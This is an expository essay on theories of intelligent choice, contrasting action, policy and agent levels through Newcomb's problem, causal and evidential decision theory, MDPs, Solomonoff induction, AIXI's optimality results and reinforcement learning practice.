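# Actions, Policies and Whole Agents: Three Levels for a Theory of Intelligence

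## What a theory of intelligence can evaluate: an action, a policy or an agent

A theory of intelligent choice is an account of what it means for a person or a computer program to choose well. Economists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed several such theories, which conflict in some cases that look simple. Part of the conflict is over what to rank. A theorist may rank the single actions open to a chooser at one moment, or policies, which are rules covering every situation the chooser could meet, or whole agents, which are physical systems with their own hardware, running costs and weak points. Cole Wyeth, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Waterloo, drew this distinction in an essay on an online forum and returned to it in a sequel dated 20 February 2025. Wyeth calls the three kinds action theory, policy theory and agent theory.

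### Actions, histories and policies

Researchers in artificial intelligence usually describe choice as a series of steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment, which is everything the agent interacts with, returns an observation and often a reward. For a chess program, the actions are its moves and the observations are the opponent's replies. The history is the sequence of actions and observations so far. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every possible history. A chess policy therefore specifies what to do in a vast number of positions that never arise in the game being played.

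Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call a model dualistic when the agent and environment are separate, meaning that actions are the agent's only influence on its surroundings, which learn nothing else about it. They accept this model for programs that play chess or Go. Real agents often don't fit this model, because they are part of the environment and run on physical machinery inside it. Such agents are usually called embedded agents.

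Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the chooser's own lights. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, an act's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × u(o), summed over all outcomes o.

The probabilities of the outcomes have to depend on the act. Suppose a student decides not to study, reasoning that studying is wasted effort if they are going to pass and also if they are going to fail. The student has overlooked that studying raises the probability of passing.

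The "if" in the formula can be read causally or evidentially. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that the next toss will land heads too, though the first toss has no effect on the second. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the action whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses the action that gives the highest expected utility when taken as evidence. The student should study under either rule. To distinguish the two rules, we need a case where an action is evidence of something good that it does not cause.

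### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case of that kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A chooser faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing, and may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the chooser to take that box alone. Nothing the chooser does now can change what the boxes contain.

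A causal decision theorist takes both boxes, because doing so brings $1,000 more whatever the opaque box holds. An evidential decision theorist takes only the opaque box, because that choice is strong evidence that the million is inside. Everitt and colleagues cite a 2009 survey of philosophers in which 31.4% favoured taking both boxes, 21.3% favoured taking one, and the rest committed to neither.

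### The three levels and the ladder

In Wyeth's scheme, an action theory concerns the best action. The theorist treats the chooser as separate from the rest of the universe and ignores its internal workings. A policy theory concerns the best decision-making policy when the environment may read the policy directly, so that its details can affect the world other than through the decisions it produces. An agent theory concerns the best agent to build physically, and also takes into account the limits of the agent's computing power.

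Wyeth arranges the levels as a ladder of increasing simplification, with agent theory at the bottom and action theory at the top. A machine determines a policy, and a policy together with a history determines an action, or a probability for each action. Many machines can carry out the same policy, and many policies can prescribe the same action after a given history. An agent theorist allows the payoff to differ between any two machines. A policy theorist assumes that two machines with the same policy always fare alike. An action theorist also assumes that two policies fare alike whenever they produce the same actions in the histories that actually occur. Each step up the ladder adds an assumption that lets the theorist leave a class of differences out of the calculation.

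Those assumptions have so far been most useful at the top level, where theories evaluate actions. Reinforcement learning, the training of programs by reward, rests on action theory. This level also has a candidate for a general solution, AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent that plans against a weighted mixture of all computable environments. The middle level, where theories evaluate policies, includes functional decision theory (FDT) and updateless decision theory (UDT). An agent using FDT chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. An agent using UDT follows whatever policy is best by its prior beliefs. Wyeth knows of no useful application of either in industry. The lowest level, which concerns whole agents, has the concept of bounded optimality, the property of being the best program that a given machine can run, but in Wyeth's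 judgement it has no general formal theory.

Theories with easier mathematics are less realistic. An action theorist who plans several steps ahead will normally assume full control over the later decisions, and so miss the risk that someone sleep-deprived or poisoned will make them badly. An agent theorist can account for such risks but has a much less definite target. The best thing to build need not even be intelligent; Wyeth remarks that it may be a boat if a flood is coming. Wyeth also thinks that the levels suit different users. People already have partly formed habits and brains built by evolution, so they can most readily use advice about single actions, whereas someone designing an AI system still has to choose its policy and program.

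### One pair of boxes at each level

Newcomb's boxes can be carried down the ladder one rung at a time. Dollars stand in for utility throughout.

Suppose first that nobody predicts the choice, and a fair coin toss decides whether the opaque box holds the million. Taking that box alone has an expected value of $500,000, and taking both has an expected value of $501,000. A biased coin would change both figures but not the $1,000 difference. The choice carries no information about the toss, so CDT and EDT give the same values. Everitt and colleagues explain that the two can differ only if the action changes the probability of some hidden fact that it does not cause. Here, the only fact about the chooser that affects the payoff is which boxes they take, so a theory that evaluates actions is sufficient.

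Now put a predictor in place of the coin, one who knows the chooser's policy and forecasts correctly 99 times in 100, the rate that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, use in their version of the problem. The policy of taking one box has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. The policy of taking both yields $1,000 in 99% of cases and $1,001,000 in the remaining 1%, for an expected value of $11,000. The predictor could be far worse than this and the order would stand. If p is the rate of correct forecasts, one-boxing comes out ahead when

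p × 1,000,000 > p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000,

that is, as soon as p exceeds 0.5005. Everitt and colleagues make the same observation in general terms: when the stakes are high enough, a predictor hardly has to beat chance. They think the structure fairly common for that reason, and mention employers who judge whether a recruit is trustworthy, and programs whose source code others can inspect.

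If the contents of the box are held fixed, taking both boxes still adds $1,000, as it did in the coin case. The important difference is that the chooser's policy has now influenced the contents before the choice.

In a problem with a single decision and nothing to observe beforehand, a policy amounts to one action, so ranking policies can easily be mistaken for ranking actions. Adding an observation makes the difference clear. Suppose a lamp glows green or red, with equal chance, just before the choice. The chooser now has four deterministic policies. Suppose also that the predictor is perfect and fills the opaque box exactly when the chooser's policy is to take one box under a red lamp.

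| Policy | Payoff if green | Payoff if red | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box under either colour | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both under green, one under red | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 |
| One under green, both under red | $0 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Both under either colour | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

On a day when the lamp glows green, payment of the million depends on what the chooser would have done if it had glowed red. Nothing the chooser does that day affects the payment.

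Action theorists also plan over many steps and write the resulting plan down as a policy. The two levels differ in how the best policy can be found. If the environment responds only to actions, a theorist can work out the best action for each history separately, starting from the last step and moving back, and then combine the results. That method fails in the lamp case. Under red, with the contents of the box taken as given, the best action is to take both boxes, but a policy containing that action forfeits the million under both colours. *The Entangled Dimensions of Decision Theory*, a forum post that classifies decision theories by the combinations of principles they can consistently hold, lists a handful of features behind the failures it catalogues, including whether the environment responds to the agent's whole plan or only to its actions.

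The lowest level, the whole agent, matters when the predictor is replaced by a device that monitors the chooser's machinery and leaves the million in the opaque box only if the chooser settles on an answer within one second of computing time. One program has "take one box" stored in memory and returns it at once. Another simulates the whole situation for ten minutes and arrives at the same answer. The two programs do the same thing after every possible history, so they have the same policy, but the first gets $1,000,000 and the second gets nothing because it took too long. A ranking of policies cannot separate them, and it would be no more help if the device responded to a physical fact such as the chooser's temperature or the layout of its circuits.

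Yudkowsky and Soares would call this game unfair. They compare decision theories on fair problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on how the agent behaves in the dilemma at hand. A problem is unfair if a predictor scans the agent's brain and withholds the money because the agent follows CDT. Newcomb's problem is fair, since anyone who predictably takes one box gets the million, whatever their reason. Abram Demski draws a similar line in *Coherent Care* when he defines a decision problem. The problem may call the chooser's decision procedure on several situations and use the answers, but it may not read the source code.

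The restriction makes sense for comparing decision rules, because any rule will lose to an opponent who has singled it out for punishment. It makes less sense for a designer, who has to deal with deadlines and overheating processors. These are unfair in the same way, and a machine that finds the right answer too late still loses the money. Wyeth also questions the policy level, since it is not obvious why an environment should have access to an agent's policy but not to the program behind it. Without the restriction, however, someone can know that a device reads neurons directly and still not know which patterns of neurons it rewards. Wyeth gives this as a reason why agent theory is so hard.

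The boundary between policies and agents is also less clear than the example of the two programs suggests. In Nozick's original problem, the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the chooser to decide by tossing a coin. If policies may assign probabilities to actions, the coin-tosser has a different policy from someone who is certain to take one box, and the proviso belongs to policy theory. If a policy must name a single action for each history, the proviso concerns how the chooser arrives at an action, which is a fact about the agent. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a harder case in a footnote, a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of one particular agent would. The game's rules refer only to behaviour, but that agent can never win, while others can. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general method for turning such a game into an equivalent one that targets a different agent,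 so their notion of fairness remains informal.

### Where evidential decision theory belongs

Wyeth classifies the familiar theories differently in the two essays. The first essay classifies CDT as an action theory and both EDT and FDT as policy theories, with the qualification that EDT is only sometimes a policy theory. The sequel counts EDT, loosely, as an action theory. It also places the non-causal effects of actions, such as the link between taking both boxes and finding one of them empty, somewhere between the action and policy levels.

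The wavering has a mathematical source, which Wyeth points to in the first essay. Everitt and colleagues extended both standard theories from single decisions to long sequences, and found two natural ways to do it for EDT. The agent can treat only its next action as evidence about the hidden state of the world, which is close to action theory, or it can treat its whole policy for the rest of its lifetime as evidence, which is close to policy theory. The two versions coincide when only one decision remains, so the standard form of Newcomb's problem, which has only one decision, cannot show which version a person who takes one box is following. CDT has a single natural extension, and both essays leave it on the top rung.

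## Theories of the best action

Mathematicians began to develop decision theory in the 1700s, largely to help people win at gambling. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave it its modern form in the 1940s. In *action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory*, Wyeth treats decision theory as the original action theory and traces its influence through economics, finance, artificial intelligence and casino design.

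### One choice, then several

For a single choice, an action theorist picks the action with the highest expected utility:

best action = arg max over a of EU(a).

The term "arg max" means the option at which a quantity is largest, as opposed to the quantity itself.

Most decisions of interest come in sequences, where an action affects both the reward now and the situation later. The standard model is the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each step, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. The Markov assumption is that the current state contains everything in the history that is relevant to the future.

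Suppose a workshop owner has one machine and two working days left on a contract. Each day the owner can either run the machine or service it. If the machine is in good order, running it earns $100 and leaves it in good order. If it is worn, running it earns $60, and it then has an even chance of breaking down permanently. Servicing the machine earns nothing and leaves it in good order. The machine is worn on the first morning.

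The way to solve this is to start from the end. On the second day there is no future to protect, so the owner should run whatever is there, which brings $100 from a good machine, $60 from a worn one and nothing from a broken one. Running the worn machine on the first day is therefore worth 60 + 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0, or $90 over the two days. Servicing it is worth 0 + 100, or $100. The owner should service the machine, even though running it earns more that day. The general rule behind this calculation is the Bellman equation, where V(s) is the value of being in state s:

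V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ if s, a) × [r + V(s′)], summed over next states s′.

In tasks with no fixed end, researchers usually multiply V(s′) by a discount factor slightly below 1, which keeps the total finite. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) illustrates the need to look ahead with a program that plays one chess game after another and gets a reward only when it wins. If the program maximised only its next reward, it would play very badly, and a finer reward based on counting pieces would not fix this.

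Often the agent cannot see the state. In a partially observed Markov decision process (POMDP), it receives only an observation that depends on the state. Suppose the owner cannot inspect the machine and thinks it equally likely to be good or worn, but knows that a worn machine rattles on 95% of mornings and a good one on 5%. After a rattle, the probability that the machine is good falls to 5%. Running it is then worth 0.05 × $200 + 0.95 × $90, or $95.50, which is less than the $100 from servicing it. On a quiet morning the probabilities are reversed and running it is worth $194.50. The backward calculation now runs over the owner's beliefs instead of the states. This calculation quickly becomes hard, and Wyeth notes that the general POMDP problem is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm solves every case.

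Hutter drops the Markov assumption and treats the complete history as the state, so no state occurs twice. Hutter's equivalence theorem is that working backwards still chooses the same actions as ranking whole policies, as long as the environment responds only to actions.

### Predicting an unknown environment

The workshop owner knew all the probabilities. A general theory has to cover agents that start without them, and for prediction Ray Solomonoff proposed a solution in 1964. Imagine a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ). Solomonoff's probability for a string of symbols x is the total for all the programs that would print it:

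ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over programs p whose output begins with x.

A program of 10 bits counts eight times as much as one of 13 bits. Solomonoff induction predicts the next symbol by discarding every program whose output disagrees with the data so far and averaging the predictions of the rest by weight. It favors simple explanations but keeps every explanation that still fits the data.

The predictor's total error is bounded on any sequence that a program can print. Let K be the length in bits of the shortest such program, known as the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity, and let the error at each step be 1 minus the probability that the predictor gave to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows that the squared errors, added up over all time, come to at most ½ × ln 2 × K. If the shortest program is 1,000 bits long, the total never exceeds 347, so the errors must shrink towards zero. A similar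 bound holds for random sequences whose probabilities a program can compute.

K depends on the choice of universal machine, much as the length of a program depends on the programming language. But any universal machine can run a translator for any other, and the translator adds the same number of bits to every program. Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that changing the machine therefore changes the bound on wrong predictions only by a constant.

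### The AIXI equation

Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 by combining Solomonoff's predictor with the backward calculation. In the form that Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give, the action at step k is

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q)),

where the last sum runs over every program q for which U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ.

The formula is easiest to read from the right. U is a universal machine, and q is a program that represents the environment, taking actions as input and printing observations (o) and rewards (r). The last sum includes only programs whose output matches a given sequence of observations and rewards. The part of the sequence before step k has already happened, so any program that contradicts it is excluded. AIXI does all its learning this way. Each remaining program has a weight of 2^(−ℓ(q)), where ℓ(q) is its length, so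 simpler environments count for more.

The square bracket contains the total reward from the present step k to the last step m. The alternating maxima and sums to its left repeat the workshop calculation for each remaining step. For each possible action at the last step, AIXI averages the total reward over what the environment might return, then keeps the highest average. It uses that value in the average for the step before, and so on back to the present. The maxima and sums must alternate because the agent sees each observation before it chooses the next action.

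Suppose only two programs still fit the history, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the shorter has a probability of 80% and the longer 20%. Action A earns a reward of 1 under both programs, while action B earns 0 under the shorter and 3 under the longer. With one step left, the expected reward is 1 for A and 0.6 for B, so AIXI takes A. With three steps left, AIXI begins with B, because the reward reveals which program is right. If it is the shorter one, AIXI switches to A and collects a total of 2. If it is the longer one, AIXI stays with B and collects 9. The average is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 9 = 3.4, and no plan that begins with A averages more than 3. Practical learning systems usually need a separate rule for when to explore, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that in AIXI the trade-off between short-term loss and long-term gain is implicit in the equation.

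AIXI's next action is an input to the programs and never alters their weights. AIXI therefore treats the action as a cause, not as evidence about which world it is in, as causal decision theory does. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, study a variant that does treat actions as evidence. The reward total is easier to change, and *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces it with a general utility function over histories, which must be continuous to ensure that an optimal policy exists.

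No computer can carry out the equation, because no algorithm can determine in general which programs produce a given output. Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXItl. By a somewhat restricted standard, it does at least as well as any agent program that is at most l bits long and takes at most time t per step. AIXItl itself needs time on the order of t × 2^l per step, which is more than 10^30 times t even when l is only 100.

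### What the model assumes

Wyeth and Hutter compare AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and has no reason to think that the game is simulating them. Demski and Garrabrant use the same comparison and add that the player can hold the whole game in mind and never has to think about their own brain. The comparison illustrates three assumptions that often fail outside games.

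Theories of the best action make the dualistic assumption that an agent affects the outside world only through its actions. The environment program q receives no other information about the agent. But a poker player whose hands shake during a bluff gives opponents information that is not in the bet. An action theorist who evaluates the bluff from the bet alone will rate it too highly.

Each later maximum in the equation also assumes that the agent will have full control over its later actions. Suppose the workshop owner has an even chance of oversleeping and missing the second day. Servicing the machine is then worth only $50 and running it is worth $75, so the earlier advice was wrong. A theorist who foresees the problem can add oversleeping to the model as a chance event, but the theory doesn't supply that correction. A program would lose control in a similar way if someone overwrote its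 code, and Wyeth and Hutter point out that AIXI assumes this will never happen.

AIXI also leaves out the time, energy and risk involved in thinking. A chess player who examines every line to the end runs out of time. A battery-powered rover that computes the ideal route until its battery is flat will never drive it, and nothing in AIXI's equation links the length of the calculation to the battery's charge. Demski and Garrabrant describe a subtler danger, that an agent searching for a good plan may create a subsystem within its reasoning that has aims of its own.

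### What the proofs show

The backward calculation is optimal by construction for an agent that knows its environment. It is harder to determine how well AIXI does when it has to learn. *From AGI to ASI* restates the basic result that AIXI achieves the highest expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more heavily. Shane Legg and Hutter turned this average into a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI scores highest by definition.

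The average depends on the universal machine, however, and Leike and Hutter show that a bad choice can keep AIXI following a foolish policy. Their "dogmatic prior" takes any computable policy and adds an environment that behaves like AIXI's usual mixture of programs as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first departure from it. On a reward scale from 0 to 1, the added environment can have a probability of about 99%. Departing from the policy is then worth at most 0.0099, so AIXI follows it as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so. It also never learns that the penalty isn't real, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until the agent departs from the policy.

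In a task that rewards each correctly predicted bit, such a prior can make AIXI follow a policy that gets only one bit in three right, which is worse than guessing. If AIXI looks only one step ahead, the threat does not affect its choices, and it predicts well.

Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for agents with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with random bits before using them, so every action has the same expected consequences and every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops AIXItl from acting at all.

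Solomonoff's predictor avoids this problem because it observes the next symbol whatever it predicted, so every error shows up in its data, whereas an agent observes only the results of the action it took. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict the value of its own behaviour, but does not necessarily learn to predict the value of the actions it avoids.

One could object that a sensible designer would not choose such contrived machines. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines are unnatural, but find it hard to define a natural one. One suggestion is to require that the machine and some standard machine can each run the other's programs with a short translator. For the dogmatic prior with a threshold of 0.01, the translator in one direction takes only 7 bits, and the length of the other depends mainly on how complicated the favoured policy and the standard machine are. The requirement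 also leaves the choice of standard machine open. Markus Müller tried to avoid that choice by looking for a stable probability distribution over all universal machines, but found that none exists.

Other guarantees are weak. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal. For any policy and any rival, some computable environment rewards the policy and punishes the rival when they first choose different actions, so no rival can do at least as well in every environment. The Legg–Hutter measure has a similar problem. For any chosen margin, there is a universal Turing machine for which a policy of doing nothing scores within that margin of the maximum.

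A more demanding standard is that the agent should be self-optimising, meaning that its average reward approaches that of an agent that knew the environment from the start. Hutter shows with a simple example that no agent can achieve this in every environment. In one world, taking action 1 first gives full reward forever and taking action 0 first gives none; in another world, the consequences are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in fails completely in one of them.

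Even without permanent traps, learning by acting can be slow. Hutter describes an environment that works like a combination lock, where only one of N outputs earns a reward and the agent can find it only by trying them. A lock with a million combinations takes about 20 bits to describe, but an unlucky agent will make almost a million errors. An agent's errors can therefore grow exponentially with the length of the environment's description, whereas a predictor's grow at most in proportion to it.

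The positive results apply to narrower classes of environments. Hutter's main theorem here is that if some policy is self-optimising across such a class, then so is the agent that plans against a weighted mixture of that class. Suitable classes include slot-machine problems with unknown odds, repeated games, prediction tasks, and ergodic MDPs, which are roughly those where no mistake is permanent. The agent's mixture covers only the class in question, so the result does not carry over to AIXI, which uses a universal mixture.

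*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) recalls a conjecture that AIXI would eventually act optimally in every computable environment. The conjecture is false, because AIXI can fail to do so if it has a bad prior. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, cite a broader result from 2011 that no deterministic policy can guarantee that its value will eventually stay within a small margin of the best in every computable environment. Extra exploration helps. One method is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws an environment at random from its current beliefs and acts for a while as if it were the true one. But exploration can be dangerous. Leike and Hutter discuss an exploring agent that must sometimes take actions it knows are very likely to be harmful. They also point out that an agent can meet the standard of eventually acting optimally by entering a trap where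 every action is equally bad.

### The practical record

Researchers have built agents directly on AIXI's design. MC-AIXI-CTW replaces the sum over all programs with a sum over small prediction trees, and the full planning calculation with random sampling of possible futures. On an ordinary desktop computer, it learned tic-tac-toe, a simple form of poker and a reduced version of Pac-Man without being told the rules. MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also combined a learned model with planning, but on a much larger scale. Its model predicted rewards and good moves, and it used the model to search ahead before each move. It reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and shogi, and set a record on a suite of Atari games.

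Most practical reinforcement learning is less like AIXI. Kim and Lee describe the dominant approach as model-free, meaning that the system learns from experience how good its actions are, or which to take, without modelling the environment. Language models were also trained this way. Developers first based the reward on people's comparisons of answers. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model it had trained to reason largely by rewarding correct final answers to mathematics and programming problems. In 2025 and 2026, developers also used reinforcement learning to train language-model agents for longer tasks with software tools.

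A typical training step looks nothing like the AIXI equation. The model attempts a task and receives a score R, and the training program then adjusts the model's parameters θ according to

change in θ ∝ (R − b) × ∇ log π(a | h).

Here π(a | h) is the probability that the model gave to action a after history h, ∇ is the direction in parameter space that raises that probability fastest, and b is a baseline such as the average score. The update makes actions from better-than-average attempts more likely and the others less likely. No step computes a best action, and in use the model usually draws its next piece of text at random from the probabilities it has learned.

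These successes belong to action theory, because adjusting a policy's parameters is a way of solving a problem that action theory defines. Policy theory is for cases where a policy has effects beyond its actions, and the training rule assumes that it has none. The formula gives the right direction, on average, only if the parameters affect the score solely by changing the actions. If someone inspected the parameters and set the reward accordingly, the formula would miss that effect. When a policy has no effects beyond its actions, Hutter's equivalence theorem also shows that searching for the best policy and searching for the best action lead to the same behaviour.

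The equivalence is exact only when the designer can set the action after each history independently. In a neural network, the same parameters determine the response to every history, so an adjustment that improves one response may worsen another. The best network of a given size may therefore fail to take the best action in many situations, and finding that network is partly a question about machines, which belongs to agent theory. Thinking and acting are also harder to separate in language models. A model that reasons in writing produces its reasoning as a series of outputs, and a developer can lower the reward for longer reasoning. The action-theoretic problem then accounts for the length of the written reasoning, but not for the computation needed to produce each word.

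The record is weaker evidence for AIXI in particular. A language model begins reinforcement learning with habits acquired from a vast amount of human text, so it doesn't have to discover by trial which actions are worth considering. This avoids much of the exploration problem but doesn't solve it for an agent that starts from nothing. Until recently, every agent proved optimal over such general environments relied on an explicit model of the environment. Kim and Lee have produced a model-free one, AIQI. It predicts the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but occasionally acts at random. They prove that it eventually comes within any chosen margin of optimal, provided that its hypotheses include the true pattern of rewards under its own behaviour. This brings the theory closer to practice, though AIQI still uses an idealised collection of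 hypotheses and is not necessarily self-optimising.

Wyeth expects the assumptions of action theory to hold most of the time in worlds like ours, and advises designers to start from them and correct for their flaws as necessary. The successes of reinforcement learning support that advice for tasks like board games and programming exercises, where the score depends on the moves or the code. But they are not evidence about tasks where someone else can predict the agent's action and respond before the agent acts.

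## Actions that matter through more than their direct effects

A choice can be linked to an outcome that it does not directly bring about. In Newcomb's problem, people who take only one box tend to find a million dollars in it, though their choice doesn't put the money there. Wyeth places such links between the action and policy levels, but the sequel, *what makes a theory of intelligence useful*, doubts that they matter outside a narrow class of problems. Five kinds of link fit this description, and they call for different levels of theory.

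### Five channels

The most familiar way an action can matter beyond its direct effects is through its indirect ones. A shopkeeper who cheats a customer gains a few dollars today but loses business once word gets around. The act causes the loss, so an action theorist only needs a model that includes long-term effects. *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) excludes reputation from Newcomb's problem by stipulating that choosers have no reason to influence later predictions, which probably means that nobody may play twice.

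An intention can also affect other people's decisions before anyone acts on it. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a traveller dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift in return for $1,000 on arrival, and can tell with 99% accuracy whether the traveller is lying about paying. The traveller's intention might show in their voice and so affect the driver's decision. This link is entirely causal, but it starts from the intention, because the payment comes too late to affect the rescue. The case therefore requires policy theory, unless the theorist counts forming an intention as an action.

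A predictor may go further and simulate the chooser, by copying their brain or program and recording what the copy does when it faces the boxes. Copying is a causal process that begins with the chooser's policy, so policy theory normally covers this case too. But the chooser may be the copy, in which case the present action determines what goes into the box, and an action theory may be enough.

Two choosers can also be correlated because something in their past shaped them both. Siblings from one household, for example, may share a tendency to cooperate. Neither sibling's choice causes the other's, and changing one sibling's policy would not change the other's. But each sibling's choice is still evidence about the other's, so the correlation matters to an evidential theory of action. A causal theorist ignores it when ranking either actions or policies.

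Subjunctive dependence is harder to classify. Yudkowsky and Soares define it as the relation between two physical systems that compute the same function. Two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe give the same answer to the same sum, even if their designs differ. If both are pink, that is only correlation, because one would still be pink if the other had been green. A scribe who copies a calculator's answer depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. They think a predictor with an accurate model of the chooser is like the second calculator. An imperfect model weakens the dependence without removing it. FDT relies on this relation and belongs to the policy level.

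It is hard to say what would follow if the function had a different output. A deterministic decision procedure has only one output for a given input, just as a sum has only one answer, so the supposition contradicts logic. Yudkowsky and Soares have no general account of how to reason from such suppositions, and regard this as FDT's main drawback relative to CDT. They reply that mathematicians manage to reason about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictory.

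### How strong a link has to be

An evidential agent will act on any of these links if it is strong enough for the stakes. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's accuracy p has to exceed 0.5005, as the earlier calculation showed. For a possible prize M in the opaque box and a sure sum K in the transparent one, the general condition is

p > ½ + K/(2M).

If the prize is only ten times the sure sum, the threshold rises to 0.55.

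The formula assumes that the predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of chooser. Suppose 99% of people take both boxes and a lazy predictor forecasts "both" every time. The predictor is right in 99% of cases but never right about anyone who takes one box. If p₁ is the accuracy for people who take one box and p₂ for people who take both, the condition becomes

p₁ + p₂ > 1 + K/M,

which is 1.001 for the usual sums. The lazy predictor reaches only 1, so even an evidential agent should take both boxes.

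The accuracies must also hold given everything the chooser knows. In a story Neal examines, the predictor asks a philosophy student only whether she studies philosophy. She knows that her fellow students overwhelmingly favour taking both boxes, so before deciding she can infer that the opaque box is empty. Her choice adds no information, and she should take both boxes under either theory. Neal thinks a better-designed statistical predictor could exceed 0.5005 accuracy with present technology, without giving the chooser such a clue. Even then, Neal would take both boxes, since the choice comes too late to change their contents.

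The prisoner's dilemma usually needs a stronger link. Two players choose whether to cooperate or defect, without communicating. A player gets 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 for cooperating against a defector. Let q be the probability that the other player's choice matches one's own, whichever choice one makes. Cooperating is worth 3q, and defecting is worth q + 5(1 − q). An evidential agent cooperates when

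3q > 5 − 4q, that is, when q > 5/7, or about 71%.

A causal agent defects for any value of q, because defecting earns 2 more against a cooperator and 1 more against a defector. Neal also recommends defection on the usual assumptions. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) considers players whose choices match 80% of the time. With the payoffs above, cooperating would then earn 2.4 on average and defecting 1.8.

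The threshold gives a way to test Wyeth's suspicion that such links fade rapidly between complex systems that are not exact copies. Suppose that two players' reasoning stays aligned with probability s, in which case they make the same choice, and that otherwise their choices match half the time by chance. Their choices then match with probability q = s + (1 − s)/2, which exceeds 5/7 when s exceeds 3/7, or about 43%. Suppose also that they reason in steps and that each step carries a 1% risk of permanent divergence. After n steps s is 0.99ⁿ, which stays above 3/7 for 84 steps. With a risk of 0.1% per step, it would stay above 3/7 for 846 steps.

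In this simple model, Wyeth is right about long and delicate chains of reasoning. The link weakens exponentially, and small differences between the players eventually break it. But how strong the link must be depends on the payoffs. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a dilemma between psychological twins who get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. A lone defector gets $1,001,000 and a lone cooperator gets nothing. These are the payoffs of Newcomb's problem, so the threshold is again 0.5005, and the players' reasoning needs to stay matched only 0.1% of the time. If each step has a 1% risk of breaking the link, the link stays strong enough for 687 steps.

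The model also assumes that a divergence is never corrected. Calculators of different designs agree because each is built to reach the correct answer. Two capable systems may likewise reach the same conclusion by different routes when a question has a clear answer. Wyeth's claim is more plausible for questions without a clear answer.

A high rate of agreement can also be misleading. Two strangers who each independently cooperate 90% of the time will match 82% of the time, well above 5/7. Yet each has a 90% chance of meeting a cooperator whatever they do, so cooperating is worth 2.7 on average and defecting 4.6. Testing for a link requires comparing how often one player cooperates when the other cooperates with how often they cooperate when the other defects.

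### Evidence from the next action or the whole policy

To extend both theories to sequences of choices, Everitt and colleagues use a model in which a hidden state s, such as the contents of a box or an undetected illness, influences both what the agent does and what it observes. For a single choice, the theories assign these probabilities to an observation e after an action a:

EDT: Σ P(e given s, a) × P(s given a)

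CDT: Σ P(e given s, a) × P(s)

Both sums run over the hidden states. Unlike a causal agent, an evidential agent revises its belief about the hidden state based on its action.

In a sequence, the agent has a history h before each action, and each observation has a utility u(e). The value of following a policy π is

V(h, a) = Σ P(e) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)], summed over observations e,

where V(h, a, e) is the value of continuing with π afterwards. The theories differ in the probability that they use for P(e):

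| Theory | Probability of the next observation | Belief about the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | P(e given h, a) | P(s given h, a) |
| Policy-evidential | P(e given h, a, rest of π) | P(s given h, a, rest of π) |
| Causal | P(e given h, do(a)) | P(s given h) |

The notation do(a), from Judea Pearl's work on causality, means that someone sets the action from outside, so it no longer depends on what would normally have produced it. A policy-evidential agent's evidence includes what it would do in situations that never arise.

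The causal theory can be divided in the same way, into a version that sets the next action alone and a version that sets all the future actions a policy prescribes. Everitt and colleagues prove that the two versions are equivalent. Setting an action from outside removes its value as evidence and leaves its effects. An action affects only what comes after it, so an action set for Thursday cannot change the probability of what the agent observes on Wednesday. The next observation therefore has the same probability whether the theory sets the next action alone or the later ones too.

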